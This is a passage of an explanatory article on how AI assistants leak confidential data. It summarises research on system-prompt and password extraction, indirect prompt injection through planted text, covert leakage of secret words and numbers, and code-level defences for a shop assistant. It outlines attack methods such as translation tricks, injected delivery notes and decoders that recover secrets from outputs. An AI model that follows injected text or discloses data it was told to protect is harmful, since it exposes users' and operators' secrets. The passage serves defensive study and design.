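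The benchmark's exact search misses hints and paraphrases, and it marks a correct answer as a failure if the model words the information differently. Even with a score of 100%, meaning no disclosures in 500 scenarios, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

Letting models reason before answering did not reliably help. Users entitled to the information became slightly more likely to get it, but some models, such as Qwen-3 8B, became more likely to leak it. Gemini 2.5 Flash often included the password in the summary of its reasoning even when its answer did not reveal it, so an application that displayed or logged those summaries would have disclosed the password. Models also tended to perform worse when Sam and colleagues required several passwords in the right order over a longer conversation.

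A few lines of ordinary code can compare two passwords without making either error. Sam and colleagues recommend checking passwords outside the model and suggest that developers perhaps shouldn't give models access to confidential information at all.

### Agents with access to other people's records

An agent can disclose data that wasn't in its context at the start, because it can use tools to fetch more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition in spring 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan AI and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In 44 simulated workplaces, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 leading models to break their rules. In one example, an attacker persuades an AI medical assistant to look up another patient's records and disclose them.

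Attacks aimed at breaching confidentiality succeeded in 17.1% of sessions. The rate was 7.8% when the attacker typed to the agent directly and 29.8% when the attacker planted text in material the agent would read. For the shop, this suggests that an instruction hidden in an order's delivery note may be more dangerous than a pushy customer in the chat window. The competitors were skilled and had prizes to win, so these rates do not describe ordinary users. But every model broke its rules in every category of test.

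The organisers later replayed 4,700 of the most effective attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single query broke between 20% and 60% of the rules tested, depending on the model, and ten queries broke close to 100% for most models. These figures are inflated because the organisers selected attacks that had already worked. Real attackers can do the same, though, and attacks that had worked on a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too.

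### Training models to rank instructions by source

Most of these results come from models that their makers have since replaced. The makers have worked on this weakness, mainly by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, the same ranking of messages by role that the harmony format uses. Under this ranking, the developer's instruction to protect a password overrides a user's request for it.

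*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to keep to a high-ranking rule more reliably when another message conflicts with it. They wrote simple tasks, each with a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checked whether a reply broke it. A second model, the attacker, wrote a conflicting message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and used the result to revise it. GPT-5-Mini then practised on the finished attacks and was rewarded each time it kept to the rule. As it improved, the attacker had to find attacks that were harder to resist.

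Even before this training, GPT-5-Mini kept the password in 98% to 99% of tests drawn from Gandalf, a public game much like Immersive Labs'. On attacks from Tensor Trust, another older game, the training raised its score from 86% to 94% when the rule was in the system message, and from 76% to 91% when it was in the developer message. Simply asking a recent model for its password, or copying a trick from 2023, will usually fail.

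The researchers also had to stop the model from learning to refuse whenever it saw the word "password", so they included tasks in which the password was not confidential and a refusal counted as a failure. Without these tasks, the model's average score for answering legitimate requests dropped from 95% to 83%, the same trade-off that Sam and colleagues had seen in GPT-4o. The finished model handled legitimate requests in the Tensor Trust tests about as well as before (90% against 91%), but it did slightly worse in general conversation.

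Guo and colleagues then hired 127 people to attack the models, and these people could revise their attacks after each failure. They shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. Some tasks involved keeping passwords and PINs secret, but others involved rules about format and banned words, so the results are not purely about disclosure.

| Version | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks broken in the end |
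|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After hierarchy training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second check on the output | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Training cut attackers' final success rate by two thirds, even though they tried harder against the trained model. They still broke about one task in nine against it, using methods that failed about 250 times for each success.

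### How current models compare

OpenAI's own tests show further progress in 2026. In August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave rates of 0.01% and 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in training, so Astra had already faced similar attacks.

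Gray Swan's external test was harder for the models. It used 1,810 indirect attacks from Gray Swan's own competitions, with goals that included stealing data, destroying data and making unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. These scores cover many kinds of rule-breaking, and neither company gives a separate figure for disclosing secrets.

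A developer who picks one of these models gets far better protection than any model offered in 2023, but many developers pick a cheaper model or keep an older one running. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 models available in October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. They put a random 16-character code in each system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it in any form, including translation. An AI agent based on a DeepSeek model, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code.

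The agent got the exact code from 296 models. It failed with 50, and 17 could not be tested, some because they produced only audio. Fifty-nine of the successes came while the researcher left the agent to work alone for about five and a half hours. Counting four newer models added at the end, 170 of the 300 successes involved a language other than English, although the instruction had explicitly ruled out translation. The agent tried translation first, when all the easy targets were still available, so the high count does not show that it was the strongest method.

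The eight-in-ten figure is a share of the models in a catalogue, not of the applications people use, so a little-used role-playing model counts as much as a popular one. A model counted as broken if a single attempt succeeded, however many others had failed. The code also had no stated purpose. A model might guard a string more carefully if it were labelled as a customer's card number, but Serpa and colleagues did not test this. Still, the broken models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done well on both of PasswordEval's measures a year earlier.

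### What a low rate means against a persistent attacker

A published success rate is an average over the attacks the testers chose, and repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reports a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single injection attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some targets were evidently much harder than others.

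The setting matters as much as the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. An operator can't infer the risk to its own application from a system card, because the card's tests used different prompts, tools and secrets.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the secret. With one of the strongest current models, an instruction to withhold is probably adequate for the shop's refund policy, which customers could mostly work out anyway, or for a discount code that expires tomorrow. The carrier's API key is different because one success in ten thousand attempts gives the attacker the whole key, and the assistant never needed to see it. The fraud flag falls in between. It is worth less to a thief than the key, but a hint or an oddly worded refusal could reveal it. Most of these tests would not count that as a disclosure. *Inadvertent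 Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that some models' responses carry information about a secret even when they never state it.

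## Can a secret leak when the model never states it?

A model can refuse every request for a secret and still reveal it. In covert leakage, the output never states the secret, but an observer can infer it from the output's statistical properties, such as the subjects the model picks for stories, the numbers it puts in lists, and the length of its replies.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a related problem. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to keep the program from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could encode the data in the amount of its bill, or signal by slowing down a computer that the owner's software also uses. Lampson called the slowdown a covert channel because it wasn't intended to carry information. Such a channel is noisy, but with a suitable code, any effect, however small, can carry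 a message reliably.

Lampson worried about programs deliberately written to leak. Two experiments from 2026 found that language models can leak a secret even when no one designed them to and they have been told to keep it.

### A secret word and a short story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. They tested seven models with 15 words, and the secret word appeared in none of the stories. A reader model, normally the same model as the writer, then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

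In a harder test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the word, with no list to choose from. Holtzman and West repeated the matching test with a stronger instruction telling the writer to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the secret.

| Writer | Correct matches, "do not reveal" | Correct matches, "avoid all associations" | Exact word guessed, "do not reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|
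| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

Some of the stories gave obvious clues. When the secret was "violin", Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds an old stringed instrument, tightens the strings and draws a bow across them, which is close to paraphrasing the secret and therefore to disclosing it overtly. When the secret was "cactus", Opus 4.6 sent its heroine back to Arizona, to a house with a greenhouse full of succulents, and the reader needed nine guesses.

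The stronger instruction pushed most scores far below 50%, so the reader usually chose the wrong story. Given the secret "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety, which seemed less related to "patience" than a story written with a different secret. An observer who knows that the model is avoiding its secret could reverse the reader's answers and be right 91% of the time for GPT-5.4. Only DeepSeek's stories were roughly neutral.

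The stronger instruction did help against open-ended guessing. Across all seven models, readers given 20 guesses found the word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The stronger instruction protects the secret from someone who has no idea what it might be, but much less from someone choosing between two possibilities, such as a customer wondering whether they have been flagged for fraud.

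The ordinary instruction to keep the word secret also reduced leakage in four of the five models that Holtzman and West examined most closely. When these four models received the word without a request for secrecy, readers correctly matched 97% to 100% of their stories. The instruction lowered this rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by more for GPT-5.4. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 78% with or without the instruction.

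Models leaked more when the task left them more freedom. Short jokes leaked nothing. Opus, for example, told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and another stock joke for the other four. Most models leaked the secret in jokes with a setup of several paragraphs. Only Llama 4 clearly leaked it in five-paragraph essays, although these were nearly as long as the stories. Holtzman and West argue that a story requires many free choices, such as where it takes place and what goes wrong, and that the secret can influence any choice on which the model has no strong preference. A reply about where a parcel is involves few such choices, so it probably behaves more like a short joke.

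Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) showed no detectable leakage, but readers matched 84% of the stories written by the 70-billion-parameter version. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the figure rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Small models may be worse at keeping track of the system prompt throughout a long text.

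Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a different word to avoid thinking about the secret. For Llama 4, matches on the real secret fell to 51%, about chance, while the decoy was detectable 71% of the time. Opus and DeepSeek improved by 16 to 19 points, and Sonnet hardly improved. In 75 trials where readers guessed freely, they named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. A decoy can therefore displace some of the secret's influence, but not reliably enough to protect anything valuable.

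These percentages are less precise than they look, because each model's 420 comparisons pair only 15 stories with one another, so one very revealing story counts many times. The evidence that all seven models leak is also weakest for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, the cases that matter most to a defender. Gemini's score under the ordinary instruction was only just distinguishable from chance, and Opus and DeepSeek did no better than chance when they read GPT-5.4's stories. The effect is more convincing for the other models because different readers could detect it. When the secrets were randomly chosen nouns, the scores fell to between 60% and 70%.

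### Recovering a number

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, by Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, frames the problem as a game. A challenger picks a model and a context that contains a secret. An attacker sends a fixed number of prompts from an allowed set and reads the responses. The attacker then answers a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether it mentions a pregnancy, and wins if the answer is right. If the secret is a number, the attacker instead guesses each digit.

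Before the game, the attacker may practise on the same public model by putting invented secrets into contexts and collecting the responses. The attacker then trains a smaller model, the decoder, to infer the secret from a response. The attacker sees only text, as any customer would, and can reuse the decoder against any application that runs on that model. Collecting all the practice responses for two-digit secrets on Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $134.

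The researchers measured leakage partly by channel entropy, the uncertainty about the secret that remains once the decoder has read the responses. If the decoder gives the correct digit in position *i* the probability *q*ᵢ, the channel entropy is the average, over all test secrets, of

−log₂ *q*₁ − log₂ *q*₂ − … − log₂ *q*ₙ

for a secret of *n* digits. A decoder that has learned nothing gives every digit a probability of one tenth, which makes 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for two digits. A decoder that is always right and completely certain scores zero. The drop below 6.64 bits is a lower bound on the mutual information between the secret and the responses, because a better decoder might extract more.

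Fairoze and colleagues told eight commercial models never to reveal, hint at or encode a secret number. The models refused all 160 direct requests, although these were much cruder than the attacks professional testers use. The researchers then sent harmless prompts, such as a request for 20 random two-digit numbers.

The best decoders recovered every two-digit test secret exactly from both Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Channel entropy fell to 2.06 bits for Opus and 0.54 bits for Gemini. It can stay above zero even when every guess is right, because a decoder may rank the correct digit first but give it a probability below 1. With four digits, exact recovery was 82% on Opus and 44% on Gemini, against 1 in 10,000 by chance. With eight digits, decoders recovered at best 41% of the individual digits, against 10% by chance, and the leading digits were the easiest to recover.

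Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked little when the secret had two digits and, by the overall measures, nothing when it had four or more. Grok's result is less clear, though, because the best attack on the secret's first digit alone still succeeded more than 30% of the time when the secret had eight digits.

Each score is the best result across 18 prompts and several decoders for that model and secret length, so an attacker who has to choose a prompt and decoder in advance may do worse. The attacker also has to know the secret's length, because each decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The secrets were uniformly random, whereas real PINs often follow patterns such as dates, which could make recovery easier or harder.

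Leakage depended heavily on the prompt. Requests for lists of numbers of the right length leaked the most, while requests for recipes, quizzes and creative paragraphs leaked nothing detectable about a two-digit secret. But in a separate test with 178 prompts from real users and a one-digit secret, a decoder identified the digit from Opus's replies 61% of the time, even after the researchers deleted every digit from the text. Decoders trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the signal seems to be real, but the test had only 80 cases and ten possible secrets.

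Fairoze and colleagues also tested a more aggressive attacker, who used prompt injection to extract a nine-digit Social Security number from a personal assistant. Direct requests never produced the number. The attack recovered the leading digit in 97.1% of trials on Opus 4.6 and 88.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those trials, it also recovered the other eight digits 76.5% of the time on Opus and 46.8% on Gemini. But Opus wrote the number out openly in 69 of its 70 trials, so most of its result is overt disclosure. Gemini never wrote the number out, yet the attack still recovered all nine digits in 29 of 70 trials.

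### How avoiding a secret reveals it

When Holtzman and West told Sonnet 4.6 to avoid all associations with its secret, it set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead. Someone who read all 15 stories could have worked out that the one written with that secret was among the four or five set elsewhere.

Fairoze and colleagues think that much of their result is due to suppression, meaning that a model systematically avoids writing the value it has to protect. In an idealised example, a model is hiding the number 47, and a user gets it to write 1,000 random numbers between 00 and 99. It picks evenly among them, except that it never writes 47. The chance that any other given number, such as 62, is also missing is about 0.99^1000, or 0.00004, so the chance that at least one of the 99 other numbers is missing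 is about 0.4%. An observer who finds only one number missing can therefore be almost sure that it is the secret.

The attack needs a lot of output. In a list of 100 numbers, about 36 besides 47 would be missing by chance. For a four-digit secret, the observer would need nearly 150,000 numbers to be as confident as in the two-digit example. An attacker can reduce that number by finding one digit at a time and then asking for numbers that begin with the digits found so far, which leaves fewer possibilities to check. This method raised exact recovery of four-digit secrets on Opus from 44% to 82%, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro it did worse than a fixed prompt.

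Real models do not choose numbers evenly, and most don't avoid the secret completely. The researchers therefore defined suppression as

1 − *P*(secret) / *P*(uniform)

where *P*(secret) is how often the model writes the protected number and *P*(uniform) is how often it would appear if all numbers were equally likely. A score of 1 means the model never writes it, and 0 means it writes it as often as chance would predict. Opus scored 0.63, so in a list of 1,000 two-digit numbers the secret would appear about four times instead of ten. Nobody would spot that by eye, but a decoder that has seen thousands of lists from the same model can.

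Two findings support this explanation. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the one that the instruction protected and did no better than chance on the others. Opus wrote the protected number two to eleven times less often than its neighbours, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it. Models that suppressed the secret more also leaked it more (rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models). However, that correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that don't. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret slightly more than Opus did but leaked less.

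A more forceful instruction can therefore make the leak worse. Fairoze and colleagues took decoders trained under their standard instruction and tested them under other wordings. The table gives the percentage of digits recovered from two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%.

| Wording | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 64 | 62 | 68 |
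| Standard instruction | 43 | 42 | 70 |
| One line asking the model to keep it private | 5 | 17 | 69 |
| PIN in a memory file marked confidential | 4 | 8 | 66 |

On Opus and GPT-5.4, the sternest wording of the instruction leaked the most, and casual wording leaked little or nothing. Gemini suppressed the number whatever the wording. The low figures may partly reflect a decoder trained on one wording working poorly on another, and each figure is based on only ten different secrets. Weakening the instruction would still be a poor defence, because the model may then tell the number to anyone who asks.

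Most of the models also leak a protected value far less when it doesn't stand out. When the researchers moved the value from an explicit "secret code" to one line of a memory file containing several other numbers, exact recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 38% to 3% on Opus and from 49% to 1%, the level of chance, on GPT-5.4. It stayed around 60% on Gemini. A real assistant's context usually looks more like the memory file, so the headline figures overstate the everyday risk for most of these models.

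Other work suggests that telling a model not to mention a subject can affect its writing in ways that may reveal the subject. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told a small open model not to mention various concepts while it described a scene. It never mentioned them, although they came up in 10% of its descriptions when the prompt did not raise them. Over many descriptions, that absence could itself give the concept away. The text also moved slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that an instruction not to mention something can make a model more inclined to mention it, especially when a long or related text follows the instruction.

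This may explain why secrecy instructions reduced leakage in the stories but increased it in the lists of numbers. A word like "violin" has many associations that appear in a story unless something suppresses them, while a number like 47 has so few that the main trace it leaves comes from the model avoiding it.

### Why output filters miss it

If the secret is 47, an output filter won't detect a leak in a list of random numbers that omits 47, whether it searches for the exact secret or asks another language model to judge the reply. Detecting the leak requires comparing how often 47 appears over many replies with how often it would appear if it weren't the secret, and a filter that judges replies one at a time doesn't make that comparison.

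A filter can even create the leak. Suppose a model has no tendency to suppress its secret and writes 47 as often as any other number. A filter that deletes 47 from every reply produces exactly the gap in the idealised example. (This hardly matters for a long random password, which would almost never turn up in ordinary text anyway.)

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, tested how much survives a strict filter. They put a four-digit PIN into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an instruction not to reveal it, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. Their attacker has a copy of the model, which anyone can download, and knows the wording of the prompt apart from the PIN. The attacker puts a candidate PIN *s* into the prompt and calculates how likely the model would then have been to write the lists it actually wrote.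 The score for each candidate is

score(*s*) = Σᵢ (1/*T*ᵢ) log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *s*)

where *y*ᵢ is the *i*th list and *T*ᵢ is its length in tokens. The candidate with the highest score is the attacker's guess.

From a single list, this method identified which of four PINs was in the prompt, or that there was none, 77% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers then discarded every list that contained the PIN, its digits in another order, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Accuracy stayed above 73%. With about 20 such lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly from 10,000 possibilities, and 36 of the 50 were among the top five candidates.

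Twenty lists contain only 200 numbers, too few to reveal that one value is missing among thousands of possibilities. The PIN must therefore have changed how likely the model was to write other numbers, not just suppressed a single value. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could predict the PIN's first digit from the model's internal activity with 98% accuracy just as the model began its list.

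This is the closest thing so far to an independent replication of the number experiments, and it confirms the basic effect but also shows its limits. The attack worked much less well on two other small models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. The attacker also needs the right model to score the lists, since other models were poor at scoring Qwen's. When asked for numbers between 1 and 10, Qwen wrote nearly the same list every time and leaked nothing, as with the stock jokes.

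The two studies found different effects from instructions. Telling Qwen not to let the password affect its numbers lowered the accuracy from 79% to 60%. Warning it that someone would audit the output for leaks lowered the accuracy to 44%, which is still more than twice the level of chance. The studies may differ because these instructions addressed covert leakage directly, while the formal policy in the other study mostly repeated that the number was confidential.

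Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal, or a repeat of either of the two larger experiments on the same commercial models. The number experiments can no longer be repeated exactly on the two Grok models, which their maker retired in May 2026, and the other models have been superseded by newer versions. It is hard to predict whether the newer versions leak more or less. Fairoze and colleagues argue that leakage grows with capability, and they saw it increase over successive stages of training in an open model called OLMo-3-32B-Think. Their comparison of eight commercial models is much weaker evidence, because the relationship is no longer statistically significant if either of two particular models is removed.

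### Facts about a person

Many assistants write e-mails for users whose private details they have on file, and these texts can reveal details they never state. Fairoze and colleagues took 15 facts from one user's profile, put a random selection of them into the context of Opus 4.6, and had it write routine texts. A trained classifier then judged whether each fact had been in the context. Its advantage, the share of present facts it detected minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reported as present, was 0.319. A language model that read the texts and looked for explicit mentions had an advantage of 0.058.

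In one e-mail about the user's productivity at work, the model mentioned four days of leave for a court case, and both methods detected that fact. Only the classifier detected that the context also said the user had read two books about adoption, although the e-mail never mentioned adoption.

An advantage of 0.319 is still far from reliable. The classifier detected 64% of the facts that were present, but it also reported about 32% of those that were absent. At the text-reading judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the facts that were present, while the judge detected 8%. The attacker would also need a list of candidate facts to train the classifier on. The test covered only one profile.

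An ordinary reader with no training can sometimes do better. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models as personal assistants that answered routine messages about hotels, travel, meals and meetings. The assistant's memory contained records that pointed to one sensitive fact the task did not require it to use, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. Another language model, playing the recipient, saw only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender.

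When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash never named the sensitive fact, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 named it in 0.9% of cases. But the recipient could infer it in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.3% for Gemini and 16.2% for Sonnet. These figures exclude guesses the recipient would have made anyway, which the researchers estimated from replies written without the sensitive records. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason did not lower its rate.

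Many of these leaks were attempts to be helpful. When a conference organiser asked about hotel requirements, GPT-6.1 Sol, in this case without the privacy instruction, requested a refrigerator for the traveller's insulin. The reply passed the check for direct disclosure because it did not contain the word "diabetes", although most people would say that it disclosed the illness. The study uses a list of words to separate direct from inferred leaks, so some of the leaks it counts as inferred are overt disclosures, either partial or paraphrased. Its results still show that a search for forbidden words can find almost no leakage even though, in 16% to 25% of cases, at least one of five replies lets the recipient infer the secret.

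Huang and colleagues also removed the names of the conditions from the memory, leaving only related details such as a list of diabetic supplies. With the privacy instruction in place, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked at almost the same rate as when the names were included. Deleting a diagnosis therefore helps very little if details that imply it, such as pharmacy receipts, remain in the memory.

For the shop's assistant, these experiments suggest that covert leakage is a greater threat to secrets with few possible values. The six-character discount code has about two billion possible values and the carrier's API key has vastly more, so overt disclosure remains the main danger for both. The fraud flag has only two, and a customer could learn it by noticing that the assistant is slightly stiffer about refunds than it was with a friend's account. Nobody has tested a flag like this directly, and a short, factual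 reply may reveal little. But if the flag is in the context, a developer cannot rule out such a difference by checking that the word "fraud" never appears in the replies. Keeping all information about the flag from the model prevents it from revealing the flag either overtly or covertly.

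## How can an application work without showing the model the data?

Developers can remove the customer's address, the carrier's key and the fraud flag from the model's context, and the shop's code can still use them. The model works out what the customer wants and writes the answer, while ordinary code handles the values. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, an article from Auth0, which sells login and permission software, calls this separating "decide" from "do". How to separate them depends on what the model needs the data for.

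### Selecting fields and rows

Often the code that fetches a record can pass the model only the fields a task needs. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the shop's order function reads the full record, builds a new object from the tracking status and expected delivery date, and returns only that object to the model, so other fields, such as the customer's date of birth, never enter the context.

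The code should list the fields that the model may receive. If it lists forbidden fields instead, a column that someone adds to the database later, such as a credit score, will go to the model until somebody adds it to the list. Listing the permitted fields takes work, since a developer has to decide which fields each task needs, and a customer with an unforeseen question gets no answer until someone writes a function for it.

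Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* applies the idea to agents that write their own programs. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools.) In one example, an agent needs the pending orders from a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows. With ordinary tool calls, all the rows enter the context. If the agent instead writes a program to filter the spreadsheet, the model receives only what the program prints, in this case a count and five sample rows. A program can also copy the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from one service to another without the transcript entering the model's context, which may save 50,000 tokens.

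In this arrangement, the model writes the filter, so an attacker who controls the model can have it print all 10,000 rows. The filter therefore prevents accidental exposure but not attacks. It becomes a security boundary only when the developer's own code selects the rows, or when software outside the model's control checks what the program prints. Anthropic adds that running an agent's programs safely requires a sandbox (a closed-off environment), resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

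### Filtering documents by the user's permissions

An assistant that answers from a document collection has to select which documents the model sees, as well as which fields. Auth0, which sells a product for this purpose, considers unauthorised retrieval the most common way for agents to disclose sensitive information.

The application first identifies the user from their login, not from anything in the chat. Code then looks up which documents that person may open, limits the search to those, and puts only the resulting passages into the context, so the model never receives a passage the user could not have opened. Each stored passage must carry the access rules of its source document, and those rules must stay current. Otherwise, someone who left a project last month will still get answers from its files.

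A developer might instead retrieve the best passages regardless of permissions, then check the finished answer for anything the user isn't allowed to see. But by then the model has read the passages, and output filters miss paraphrases and covert leakage. Even a model that refuses to answer may leak the documents. Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting the Shadows*, studied applications that show users the most probable candidates for the next token. The top candidate might be "Sorry", while the sixth began reciting the retrieved documents, and an attacker could get the model to continue from there.

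Filtering documents by the permissions of the user who asks protects them only from that user. If the agent then e-mails somebody with fewer permissions, the code also has to filter by the recipient's permissions.

### Returning an answer instead of the data

Sometimes the model needs a conclusion but not the data behind it. To apply the rule about late parcels, code can compare the expected delivery date with today's date and return yes or no to the model. Sam and colleagues recommended this solution for passwords, and it works because an attacker cannot change the result of a date comparison with persuasive text.

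A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but a model that can choose its questions can combine the answers to work out the data. Suppose the shop gave its assistant a function that reports whether a customer was born before a given date. Each answer can halve the number of possible dates, so 16 questions are enough to find the right one among the roughly 36,500 in a century. A function that only confirms or rejects a complete date is much safer. Guessing at random would take about 18,000 attempts on average, and if the code locks the account after three wrong guesses, a random guesser's chance of success is about 0.008%, although someone who has found the customer's birthday on social media needs only one guess. The lateness check reveals even less, because the model can vary only the order number.

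The answer that code returns to the model can itself reveal a secret. If code checked the fraud flag and returned that a customer did not qualify for an instant refund, the customer might guess why. The shop can avoid this by sending every refund request to the same staff queue and giving every customer the same reply, but honest customers would then have to wait.

### Replacing values with handles

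In many tasks, the model must direct a value somewhere but does not need to know what it is. The application can then give the model a handle, a meaningless token that ordinary code later replaces with the real value. In Anthropic's example, an agent imports contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. The client, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, replaces each e-mail address with a label such as EMAIL_1 before the model sees it, and keeps a table of labels and values. When the model puts EMAIL_1 into a tool call, the client looks up the address and sends it to Salesforce. *mcp pvp*, a small open-source library, also checks the tool's result and turns any personal data in it back into handles.

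The same lookup can run on the model's replies. The model writes that the parcel went to ADDRESS_1, and the shop's code fills in the address when it displays the message. The customer sees the real address, but it never enters the model's context.

Handles should be random or simply numbered. If code computed them from the values, for example by hashing telephone numbers, an attacker could compute the handle for every possible number and look for a match. Even a random handle reveals that a value exists and what type it is. If the same value always gets the same handle, the handle also reveals to the model that two accounts share a telephone number. The model cannot do anything that depends on the value itself, such as detecting that an address has no house number, unless code provides that information separately.

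An attacker can also exploit the lookup. A hijacked model doesn't have access to the address that ADDRESS_1 stands for, but it can put ADDRESS_1 into an e-mail to the attacker, and code that replaces handles wherever they appear will fill in the address. The code therefore needs rules that specify which handles it may replace in each field of each tool. Anthropic mentions such rules as an option, but they are essential for sensitive data.

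### Letting the model use a key without reading it

Auth0's article describes a mistake its author has seen several times. A developer gives a notification tool an input for the server's key, and then has to write the key into the system prompt so that the model can fill it in. The fix is to delete that input and have the function that carries out the call read the key from secure storage. In the shop's tracking tool, the model can likewise supply an order number while the function adds the carrier's key.

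Agents that run their own programs need a further safeguard, because those programs may contact outside services directly. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a proxy, a program outside the agent's environment through which its outgoing requests pass. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy checks the destination against a list of permitted ones, adds the key and forwards the request. Some programs won't start without a key. For these, Docker's *Credentials* describes putting a placeholder in the agent's environment, which the proxy replaces with the real key only in traffic to the domain the key belongs to. The proxy in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, returns an error instead of sending the real key to any other host.

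An attacker who takes over the agent can't steal the key but can use it through the proxy while they control the agent. Other data can also leak because, as Anthropic warns, the agent can send anything it has to any permitted destination.

Proxies are also awkward to set up. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that adds keys to arbitrary requests has to decrypt and re-encrypt them. The operator also has to install a certificate so that the agent's environment trusts the proxy. Some programs ignore proxy settings. A purpose-built tool avoids these problems by making the authenticated request itself.

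None of this helps if a copy of the key is in a folder that the agent can read. Anthropic lists more than a dozen kinds of file that often contain keys. Some developers use ignore files to tell a coding agent what not to open, but Auth0 points out that these have no effect on a key that the application's code has already put into the prompt.

### Redacting what remains

Selecting fields doesn't work on free text. A delivery note might read, "Leave it with Mrs Khan at number 12, I'm in hospital until Friday." Code can redact the note by replacing the neighbour's name with a label such as NAME, or abstract it by replacing the name with "a neighbour".

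In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tested how well redaction and abstraction hide the original details by having two language models guess them from the surrounding text. Depending on the kind of prompt, the models recovered 3% to 8% of the redacted details and 6% to 15% of the abstracted ones. The comparison is a little unfair to abstraction, because the researchers abstracted only details they could not redact without spoiling the answer, and the rest of a prompt probably contains more clues to such details.

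These rates cover only details that the software recognised as sensitive. A pattern search may miss "I'm in hospital", and whatever it misses reaches the model unchanged. Redaction is therefore a last resort, for text that the task requires.

### The shop's assistant redesigned

The table applies these techniques to the shop. The last column assumes the worst case, in which an attacker dictates everything the model writes, including its tool calls, during a conversation with one customer.

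| Data | What the model saw before | What it sees now | Code that does the rest | What the attacker could still obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
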